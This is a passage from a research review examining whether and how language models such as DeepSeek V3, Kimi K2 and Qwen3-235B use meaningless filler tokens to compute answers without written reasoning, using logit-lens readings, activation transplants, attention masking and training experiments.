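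The objection is harder to rule out for the Qwen models. Qwen3.5's collapse shows that filler can change how a model responds, and Baherwani and colleagues say that some filler works by shifting the model's behaviour as well as through hidden computation. If a list of animals can make a model stop giving short answers, another filler might make it give them more reliably. That could account for a gain of a point or two, such as the 1.5 points from Fibonacci numbers. In Qwen3-235B, one gain on multiplication without examples persisted when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens from attending to the question, so work on the question at the filler positions can't have produced it.

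## What does the model do during the filler?

Accuracy scores alone can't show whether a model uses the filler to work on the question. With open-weight models, researchers can examine the vectors at the filler positions and replace them to see whether the answer changes. Brauer and colleagues did both with DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

One of their questions asks for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6), which is 80. The prompt consists of the question, the label "Filler:", ten dots and the label "Answer:", in that order. The question contains none of the three numbers, so if the vector at a dot encodes 74, the model must have recalled it.

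### Reading numbers at the dots

Brauer and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to find such numbers. At the end of a forward pass, a transformer multiplies the final vector by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector from an earlier layer. If "74" gets the highest score of all numbers at some dot after layer 50, the vector there probably encodes 74, even though the next token in the text is another dot. *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) had already applied the lens to a transformer trained to solve 3SUM with filler, but DeepSeek V3 had no such training.

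DeepSeek V3 answered 244 of 1,000 such questions correctly with ten dots. For those 244, the table gives the place where the lens most often ranked the right value first among all numbers:

| Value | In the example | Position | Layer | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First element's number | 74 | The label "Filler:" | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second element's number | 6 | A dot | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | 80 | The answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

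The two atomic numbers appear at different positions but in almost the same layer, so the model seems to look them up in parallel. The sum is clearest eight layers later. This fits the theory's prediction that parallel steps are spread across positions and serial steps across layers. But the percentages pool all 244 questions, so the model may process any single question differently.

The model seems to do the addition mostly at the answer position, not at the dots. When Brauer and colleagues combined the scores from all the filler positions, the sum was among the top two numbers for only 22% of correctly answered questions. Without filler, the sum is also clear at the answer position, but the two atomic numbers are faint and not spread over separate positions.

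The logit lens is a crude tool. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it gives no plausible predictions for some models, such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that its results can be hard to interpret even where it appears to work. Brauer and colleagues also ran their main analyses on compressed copies of the models. When they repeated this analysis on a more precise copy of DeepSeek V3, the first number and the sum were still clearest at the same positions, but the position where the second number was clearest moved by four in a row of only ten dots, so its exact location means little. A different lens, which accounts for how the later layers transform a vector, picked out the same positions and layers as the logit lens.

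The systems of equations, such as bec = 50; cad = 2bec − 21; what is 2cad − 29?, give a longer chain to follow. Brauer and colleagues checked how often each value was among the five strongest numbers in the filler region:

| Value | In the example | Among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Number given in the prompt | 50 | 22% |
| After the first multiplication | 100 | 42% |
| Value of the variable in the question | 79 | 95% |
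| After the second multiplication | 158 | 86% |
| Answer | 129 | 65% |

The number that the prompt already contains is the hardest to find, so the dots do more than carry a copy of the question.

Without filler, these values appear one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appear in the same order through the layers but are spread across the dots. When the model reasons in writing, each value appears just before the model writes it. The dots therefore seem to widen an ordinary forward pass rather than serve as a hidden chain of thought. Brauer and colleagues caution that this comparison is visual and covers a single task.

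### Finding the numbers without an answer key

In the tests above, the experimenters knew which numbers to look for. Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the numbers without knowing them in advance. They applied the lens at every filler position in the upper half of the network and subtracted each token's average score over all questions, which removes tokens that score high on every question, such as "filler". They then added up each token's scores and gave the top 50 tokens to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, without the question or the answer.

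One such list includes the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "Np", 93 and 5. The elements are evidently neptunium (atomic number 93) and boron (5). Sonnet's top two guesses contained both atomic numbers for 82% of DeepSeek V3's correct answers and 90% of Kimi K2's.

Some of this success comes from Sonnet's knowledge of chemistry. For DeepSeek V3, the two atomic numbers were the strongest numbers in the list only 35% of the time, and Sonnet found both 36% of the time when it saw only the numbers. When Brauer and colleagues kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, Sonnet still found both 39% of the time, presumably from the names of the elements. It almost never succeeded with a list from a different question. The lists therefore contain information about the particular question, in words as well as numbers.

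### When the answer is wrong

DeepSeek V3 got the other 756 questions wrong, though it usually recalled both atomic numbers. They were the two strongest numbers in the filler region for 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 34% of the right ones. The correct sum was among the top two for only 2% of the wrong answers. Kimi K2 shows the same pattern. Brauer and colleagues suggest that the atomic numbers rank higher in wrong answers because the sum isn't there to displace them.

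The missing sum is partly expected, since a model about to give a wrong answer is unlikely to represent the right one. Still, it helps explain why filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task by only 3 points. If the model already recalls both numbers but fails to add them, extra tokens for recall won't help much.

Recall does fail on some other questions. When the question asked for the last letter of a capital city, the city's name was found less often if the model answered incorrectly than if it answered correctly. The difference was 10 percentage points in DeepSeek V3 and 16 in Kimi K2.

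### From question to filler to answer

The answer position can use a number stored at a dot only if it attends to that dot. Brauer and colleagues measured DeepSeek V3's attention on questions with one fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. The answer position gives 70% to 90% of its attention to the system prompt and the solved examples, with or without filler, and adding dots changes how it divides the rest.

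| Attention from the answer position at layer 40 | To the question | To the filler |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | 15.8% | – |
| 10 dots | 3–4% | 13% |
| 100 dots | 3–4% | 18% |

The filler positions give 5% to 12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and late dots give about 20% of theirs to earlier dots. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay, in which information passes from the question to the filler and then to the answer.

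Attention weights show which tokens a position attends to, but not what information it gets from them or whether that information matters. Transformers often give a lot of attention to tokens that carry little information, because the weights have to add up to 100%. To find out whether the dots matter, the experimenters had to change what the dots contain.

### Transplanting the filler

Suppose one question asks for the age at which Mozart died plus 93, which is 128, and another asks for the atomic number of silicon plus 93, which is 107. The same filler dots follow both questions. The experimenter runs both prompts, then replaces the keys and values stored at the dots after the Mozart question with those stored at the dots after the silicon question. The model then answers the Mozart question. If the dots held nothing specific to a question, the swap should not make 107 more likely.

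Brauer and colleagues did this with 500 pairs of questions and 100 dots. Among all possible next tokens ranked by probability, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th. The model gave that answer in 13% of all pairs, and in 22% of the pairs where it had originally answered the other question correctly and the tested question incorrectly. The answer would be unlikely to switch every time, because the model can still attend to the Mozart question directly from the answer position.

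For sums of two atomic numbers, the two sums in each pair differed in only one element, such as tungsten plus carbon and silver plus carbon. The filler was 50 dots, which made 53 positions with the labels. Some runs replaced only the positions where the lens had found the element's atomic number in at least 15% of questions.

| Element that differs | Positions replaced | Rise in rank of the other answer | Model gives the other answer |
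|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 places (88 to 18) | 7.4% |
| First | 12 where the lens finds its number | 65 places | 4.4% |
| First | The remaining 41 | 12 places | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 places | 2.8% |
| Second | 16 where the lens finds its number | 49 places | 1.1% |
| Second | The remaining 37 | 12 places | 0.2% |

Twelve positions have nearly the same effect as all 53, and the other 41 have very little. This is good evidence that the lens finds numbers the model uses, because a misleading lens would be unlikely to pick out the positions that affect the answer.

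The transplants also worked on the equations, where the model has to compute the intermediate value. Over 409 pairs, the other question's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15. The model's answer changed in 35% of the pairs, but it became the other question's answer in only 6%. Most transplants that changed the answer made it wrong, as any damage to the computation might, but damage alone would not raise the other question's answer by more than 200 places.

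In these two models, the answer depends on what the filler positions hold, but that may not be why filler raises accuracy. The lens and the transplants both give clear results on sums of atomic numbers, where filler hardly improved DeepSeek V3's accuracy. The model may have used the dots for work it would otherwise have done at the last position, without doing it any better. A more direct test would block the dots' attention to the question and check whether the gain disappears. Brauer and colleagues don't report such a test, but Baherwani and colleagues ran one on Qwen3-235B.

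### A gain when the filler cannot read the question

Baherwani and colleagues changed the attention calculation so that the filler positions could not draw on some or all of the text before them. The answer position could still read both the question and the filler. These are the results for four-digit multiplication:

| Filler | Solved examples | Text hidden from the filler | No filler | Filler | Filler with text hidden |
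|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0 | Everything before it | 57.3% | 60.9% | 60.7% |
| Counting (other runs) | 0 | Everything before it | 41.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |
| Counting (other runs) | 0 | The question | 42.1% | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| Random numbers | 10 | Everything before it | 64.3% | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Random numbers | 10 | The question | 63.9% | 67.0% | 67.5% |

The gain remained in every case. When everything before the filler is hidden, the vectors at the filler positions are the same for every question, so the gain can't come from working on a particular product at those positions. The same is true when the filler comes before the question. Hiding only the question is a weaker test, because any tokens between the question and the filler could still carry information about the question.

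The gain of 3.6 points in the first row could be due to chance if we treat the scores as separate samples of 1,000 questions. But the model also assigned the right answer about 1.9 times as much probability with filler as without it, whether or not the earlier text was hidden, and the results in the other rows are in the same direction.

Smaller differences in these tests mean little. Without hidden text, counting scored between 47.2% and 50.8% in four runs of what appears to be the same condition. Baherwani and colleagues infer from a 2.7-point drop that the filler tokens build on one another, but that drop is smaller than the 3.6-point spread between those runs.

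Proposed explanations for the gain include a change in how the model distributes its attention and the answer's later position in the text. The filler might also act as a cue, especially without solved examples, when the model has the least guidance on how to respond. The cue explanation is less convincing for the random numbers, which helped even after ten examples.

### Animals and Fibonacci numbers

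Qwen3-235B may use filler differently when it counts the variables in a short piece of code. Baherwani and colleagues also examined the model's internals on this task, where a list of animals helped much more as filler than a list of Fibonacci numbers.

They first used activation patching to see how much of the accuracy gap between the two fillers they could close. They ran the model with Fibonacci numbers as filler and, one layer at a time, replaced the vectors at all the filler positions with those from a run with animals.

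| Layer | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap closed | 95% | 93% | 111% | 114% | 79% | 54% | 40% | −13% | −7% | −6% |

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit originates in the early layers. However, the high figure at layer 0 is weak evidence of where the model does the computation, because the vectors there represent little more than the words, so replacing them is almost the same as replacing the filler itself. The decline is more informative because it suggests that most of the information that later positions use from the filler reaches them before layer 70, so replacing the vectors after that has little effect.

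Replacing the vector at a single position had no meaningful effect, so the benefit is spread across the filler. The early part seems to matter most. Fifty tokens of animals followed by 50 of Fibonacci numbers worked almost as well as animals alone, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. This might be because each filler token can attend to earlier filler but not to later filler.

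They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from the average of the vectors across the filler. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. At layer 75, the probe reached 70.0% accuracy with animals, 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers and 56.0% without filler. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/150, which suggests a test set of 150 questions and a standard error of about 4 points. But the probe for animals had the highest accuracy at every layer tested from 15 upward, so its lead is probably real.

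The filler positions could only have obtained information about the code by attending to it, so the model does at least some question-specific processing there, though a probe can find information that the model never uses. This doesn't contradict the multiplication result, because Baherwani and colleagues blocked attention only on multiplication and used patching and probes only on variable counting. It remains unknown whether the gain from animals would survive if the filler positions could not attend to the code.

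### Shifted activations

Shi and colleagues offer an explanation in which the model does not use the meaningless tokens to work on the problem. They put a row of slashes before the question, and the models then wrote out their solutions. Besides the small gains on MATH-500, all six models improved on the AIME 2024 competition problems, by 0.2 to 5.2 points averaged over five runs. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

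In their explanation, the slashes take a little attention away from the other tokens in the first layer. The slashes also have nearly identical value vectors, so together they push the result in roughly one direction. For each token of the question, the output of attention becomes

new output = λ × old output + shift,

where λ is slightly below one. The next part of the layer processes each position separately and produces a long list of activations, many of them close to zero. The shift leaves fewer of them close to zero, and Shi and colleagues suspect that this helps with digits, operators and conjunctions, whose activations are close to zero more often than those of other tokens.

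To test this, they removed the slashes and pushed some of the near-zero activations outward by random amounts:

| Model | Test | Unchanged | Slashes | Shifted activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 72.4% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 43.0% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME 2024 | 11.1% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

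The direct shift gives gains of a similar size, as the explanation predicts. But Shi and colleagues chose the shift's settings separately for each model and test, which makes small gains easier to find. Similar gains also don't prove that the slashes work the same way.

Adding more slashes also affects accuracy differently from adding more filler in the no-CoT tests. Shi and colleagues used at most 70 slashes, yet accuracy fluctuated as they added them and fell sharply when there were too many. DeepSeek V3 did as well with 500 dots as with 100.

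### Different effects, or rival explanations?

Shi and colleagues describe a shift in the question's vectors. Filler after the question can't cause that shift, because the vectors at each position depend only on the text up to that point. In tests with solved examples, filler in the examples comes before the final question and could shift its vectors. But when Qwen3-235B gained from counting without examples, no filler came before the question. The filler could have changed only the vectors after it, so Shi and colleagues' explanation would have to apply to those.

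The three sets of findings therefore probably describe different effects. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 store intermediate results at the filler positions and use them. Qwen3-235B gains a few points on multiplication for some reason that doesn't depend on the information the filler positions take from earlier tokens. The slashes may improve written solutions by slightly changing how a model represents the question. More than one of these effects could occur in the same model.

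The main disagreement is over how much of each gain comes from computation at the filler positions. The best test would be DeepSeek V3 on the systems of equations, where filler raised accuracy by 30 points. If most of that gain disappeared when the dots could not attend to the question, computation at the dots would be the likely cause. If the gain survived, as it did in Qwen3-235B, the numbers at the dots would still be real but would not explain the improvement.

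Only the developers of Claude, Gemini and GPT models can run these tests on them, because the tests require access to the vectors inside the network. Outside researchers have only indirect evidence about Claude Opus 4.5, such as the finding that filler helps after the question but not before it. This evidence doesn't show what the model computes at the filler positions.

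## What changed between 2023 and the later gains?

The researchers who reported gains from late 2025 on tested more capable models than those behind the null results of 2023. The later models had also been trained differently, and the researchers used different questions and prompts. Any of these changes could have produced the gains, and the existing tests can rule out only some of them.

### More capable models

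Filler may help only models above a certain level of ability. GPT-4 was the only model that improved with filler in the 2023 tests. In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), a follow-up to the December 2025 report, filler greatly improved the results of the most capable models.

How well the model already does the task seems to matter most. This table groups the models in Baherwani and colleagues' comparison by their baselines. It leaves out models with baselines above 90%. It also leaves out Opus 4.6's arithmetic score, because discarded replies distort it.

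| Task | Baseline | Number of models | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 11% to 24% | 7 | +0.1 |
| Arithmetic | 31% to 51% | 4 | +7.2 |
| Multiplication | 31% to 43% | 3 | −0.3 |
| Multiplication | 61% to 77% | 6 | +5.8 |

Almost any aid would produce some of this pattern. The models of 2023 may have been tested on few problems that were only slightly too hard for them. If so, newer models could gain more from filler without being better at using it.

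Opus 4.5 gained 2.5 points more than the cheaper Sonnet 4.5 on arithmetic and 5.2 points more on multiplication. But the standard error of each difference is about 3 points, so this is only weak evidence that the stronger model benefits more.

Ability can't be the whole explanation either. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V3.2 had almost the same baseline on multiplication (69.6% and 70.6%), but with filler DeepSeek gained 7.3 points and Qwen lost 0.4. GLM-5 did no better with filler than the older GLM-4.7.

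In Greenblatt's follow-up, an older model also beat a newer one. The test used two-step questions, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Counting to 300 as filler raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 17% to 31%, and with filler it did better than Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 46% to 60%, the same 14-point gain from a much higher baseline.

Results from small models also count against the idea of a threshold. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* reports gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions, mostly in its smaller models. But those gains may have a different cause, such as the filler acting as a cue.

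### Better-suited questions

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that left little room for a gain. Later tests used short arithmetic problems and facts that a model can look up in parallel.

But Sachan's 2023 post, *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, had already tested questions of this kind. GPT-4's one large gain came instead on word problems that seem to need serial steps.

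Later results also don't fit the division into parallel and serial questions very well. Greenblatt compared sums of several facts, which a model can look up at the same time, with chains in which each fact depends on the last. Models did better on the sums, but by less than Greenblatt had expected. Filler helped with both. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed about 26% of the errors on two-step chains and about 17% on sums of two facts, where accuracy rose from 86.7% to 89.0%.

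Sachan had suggested that filler might help even with serial work, because a model whose addition is slightly unreliable could repeat the same sum at several positions and average out the mistakes. Sachan offered this guess mainly to show how surprising it would be if filler helped with many different tasks. Models now gain on many tasks, but nobody seems to have tested the guess.

So the choice of questions probably explains much of Lanham and colleagues' null result and less of Sachan's. It also can't explain why models differ so much on the same questions.

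### Better prompts

The later prompts had more solved examples, and the experimenters usually wrote the filler themselves:

| Test | Solved examples | Who wrote the filler | Length of filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | None | Experimenters | Up to the longest of 100 chains of thought |
| Sachan | 3 | Model | 29 tokens for the whole alphabet |
| Brauer and colleagues | 5 | Mostly experimenters | Up to 500 dots |
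| Baherwani and colleagues | 10 | Mostly experimenters | About 200 tokens in the comparison of models |

Sachan's three examples contained filler, so a lack of examples can't explain those null results. It could help explain Lanham and colleagues' null results, since Qwen3-235B gained from filler on average when given two examples, but not reliably when given none. Neither 2023 test combined solved examples with prefilled filler.

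GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 often made mistakes when they had to write the filler. A few slips shouldn't matter much, since a model that skips a number while counting to 20 still gets nearly all the extra positions. More serious disorder might matter, because scrambling the filler removed more than half of DeepSeek V3's gain on one task. Lanham and colleagues avoided such mistakes by writing the filler dots themselves, and still found no gain.

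Sachan's filler may also have been too short, since GPT-6 Astra gained much more on competition mathematics from a hundred numbers than from ten. But short filler was enough to improve DeepSeek V3's results on the systems of equations.

The undated blog post *chain-of-thought in large language models* repeats the 2022 test on newer models, with short rows of dots replacing the reasoning for GSM8K problems. It compares this with having the model answer first and explain afterwards, which is close to a no-CoT baseline. GPT-4.1 solved 47.1% of the problems with dots and 48.8% when it answered first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 68.2% with dots and 64.0% when it answered first.

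These results suggest that the old prompt produces little or no gain even in later models, but they are weak evidence. The post doesn't give the number of problems in this test, and it reports GPT-4.1's accuracy with dots as 63% in the text but 47.1% in a table. The text puts accuracy at only 27% before the blogger added solved examples with dots. If that is right, the examples made far more difference than the dots.

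### Training to reason in writing

Since 2023, developers have used reinforcement learning to train many models to write long chains of thought. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A model trained this way might learn to use extra tokens in general, even meaningless ones.

Such training isn't necessary. Brauer and colleagues note that DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 gained from filler without it. Other influences may still have contributed, such as training data containing other models' worked solutions.

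Kimi K2.5, which did have this training, gained about as much from filler as Kimi K2. On sums of two atomic numbers, filler added 8.3 points for K2 and about 9 for K2.5, although K2.5's baseline was almost 12 points higher. This is among the closest comparisons of successive models in one family, but K2.5 also differs from K2 in other ways, and its prompt included an empty reasoning section.

Recent models may have learned to use filler tokens through ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In 2023, Goyal and colleagues had to add pause tokens during pretraining to get reliable benefits, and they called making such delays useful to a standard pretrained model the most pressing next step. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 now benefit from filler, apparently without being trained to. Comparing a model before and after its later training would show whether pretraining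 was enough.

### Trying to teach Qwen3-235B to use filler

Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B, which gains from filler only in some settings, to use filler better. They first used reinforcement learning on four-digit multiplication. The prompt contained ten solved examples with filler, and the model then wrote its own filler and an answer. At each training step, the model attempted each of 32 problems 32 times, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

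Training then strengthened or weakened each attempt's answer according to

(score − average score) / average score,

where the average is over the 32 attempts at the same problem. If 8 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets a weight of +3 and each wrong one −1. If 24 are right, a right answer gets only about +0.33. Rare successes therefore count for more. Problems on which all attempts succeed or all fail teach the model nothing under this formula, so Baherwani and colleagues replaced them.

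These weights applied only from the word "Answer:" onward, so training did not directly reward the model for choosing any particular filler. It could still change what the network computed at the filler positions, because the answer depends on the vectors there.

After 114 steps, the model had become much better at multiplication. Its accuracy without examples or filler rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. But filler no longer made a measurable difference in a test on 10,000 problems:

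| Filler after training | Accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.19% | – |
| Random numbers, prefilled | 73.62% | +0.43 |
| Random numbers, written by the model | 73.30% | +0.11 |

The 95% interval for the gain from prefilled numbers is about −0.8 to 1.7 points, so the test rules out a gain of 2 points or more. Before training, random numbers had raised the model's accuracy by 0.8 to 3.6 points in five runs with ten examples. Reinforcement learning may therefore have reduced the benefit, possibly because the model learned to multiply well enough without the extra positions.

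The model developed strong preferences when it could choose its own filler. On multiplication, it settled on the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits after about 30 steps. On arithmetic, its preferences were still changing late in training. But the NATO alphabet lowered multiplication accuracy in a test after training, so the model's preference for a filler doesn't show that the filler is useful.

Baherwani and colleagues also counted how often at least one of eight attempts at a problem was right. This share was 1.07 percentage points higher when the model used filler it chose itself than when it used none, while training did little to improve the accuracy of single attempts. They speculate that filler lets the model consider several candidate answers at once, but acknowledge that more varied attempts alone would explain the result.

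They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. Opus 4.5 produced the filler sequences, and Qwen3-235B learned from them in several versions:

- The filler was either counting or ellipses.
- Training covered either the whole reply or only the answer.
- The data included either all the arithmetic problems or only those that Opus 4.5 had solved with filler.

In every version, Qwen3-235B got better at the problems, but filler gave it no further improvement. We would expect this if the useful computation happens inside Opus 4.5's network, because copying the filler can't teach another model to do that computation.

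These failures don't rule out that other training could work. Pfau and colleagues' small model also failed to learn from dots alone, and needed to train on written solutions made up of parallel steps. Baherwani and colleagues don't report trying such solutions on Qwen3-235B. Their fine-tuning also used arithmetic, on which the model had scored only 11% before fine-tuning, well below the range where other models gained.

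Filler also failed to help a standard transformer in a later experiment. *The Temporal Residual* (2026) describes how to modify a pretrained model to carry a state from each token to the next. This adds serial steps, because the model can continue a calculation from one filler token to another. The researchers fine-tuned modified and standard models with filler in place of part of the reasoning. Filler then raised accuracy by 10 points in the modified model but lowered it in the standard one. The gain disappeared when they set the carried state to zero.

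### Mixtures of experts

In 2023, a commenter on Sachan's post argued that GPT-4 was the only model in the tests that gained and probably the only mixture of experts. Another commenter guessed that GPT-3.5 might also be a mixture of experts. The first replied that GPT-3.5 was a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 are both mixtures of experts. DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of a trillion. But Qwen 3 480B has the same general design and gained little or nothing, so the design isn't enough to produce a gain. Some small dense models did gain on multiple-choice questions. If those gains have the same cause, a mixture of experts may not be necessary either.

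The commenter's more specific idea was that strange filler makes the model route a question to better experts. This is unlikely to be the main cause of DeepSeek V3's gains. If it were, scrambled numbers should help at least as much as a normal count, because they are stranger, and filler before the question should help too. But scrambled numbers helped less, and filler before the question didn't help.

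None of this shows whether a mixture of experts makes filler more useful. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 are also far larger than the dense models in these tests and were trained on different data. No test compares a dense model with a mixture of experts of similar ability and training.

### How to tell the causes apart

The best evidence would come from giving old and new models the same questions and prompts. Greenblatt's follow-up comes close because it includes GPT-4. But for its wider range of models, it reports only each model's best result with a count to 300, five copies of the question, or neither, so those results don't show how much the count itself helped. GPT-4's best was 9.7% on two-step questions and 3.9% on three-step ones.

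Filler therefore can't have given GPT-4 the 14-point gain that Opus 4 had on the two-step questions. It could still have doubled GPT-4's accuracy from a baseline of just under 5%, or had no effect. Separate figures for the three conditions would settle this, although an effect would be hard to measure at such a low score. Greenblatt's December 2025 report may contain a better comparison, but the two papers that summarise it don't mention one. The known evidence can't show how much of the change came from the models, the questions or the prompts.

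An experiment on open-weight models from one family, such as Llama 2 (2023) through Llama 4, could settle what changed. Each model would answer both the 2023 benchmarks and the later kinds of question, with both an old and a new prompt, and with and without filler. The experimenter would write "Answer:" into the reply to prevent written reasoning. A further control would put the filler before the question, to check whether any strange text has the same effect.

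The difficulty of the questions would need to vary with the model. Llama 2 might get half of its arithmetic problems right with two operations, and a later model with five. If every model starts near 50%, a larger gain in the newer ones can't simply reflect a better baseline. The possible explanations then predict different results:

| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Better use of filler in newer models | With the same prompt and equally challenging questions, newer models gain more |
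| Better-suited questions | Old models gain on the later questions, and new models gain little on the 2023 benchmarks |
| Better prompts | Old models gain with the new prompt, and new models lose their gains with the old one |

The causes could also combine. For example, filler might help only newer models, and only when the prompt includes solved examples, so the test needs every combination of model, question and prompt. If filler changed 13% of the answers, as in the invented example for McNemar's test, the standard error of the difference between two models' gains would be about 1.6 points with 1,000 questions per condition. A 5-point difference would be easy to detect.

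To separate the effects of training, researchers would need versions of one model from different training stages. DeepSeek V3 and the reasoning model R1 share a base model, so researchers could test all three with the same prompts. Architecture would be harder to isolate because researchers would have to train a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model on the same data until the two reached similar baselines.
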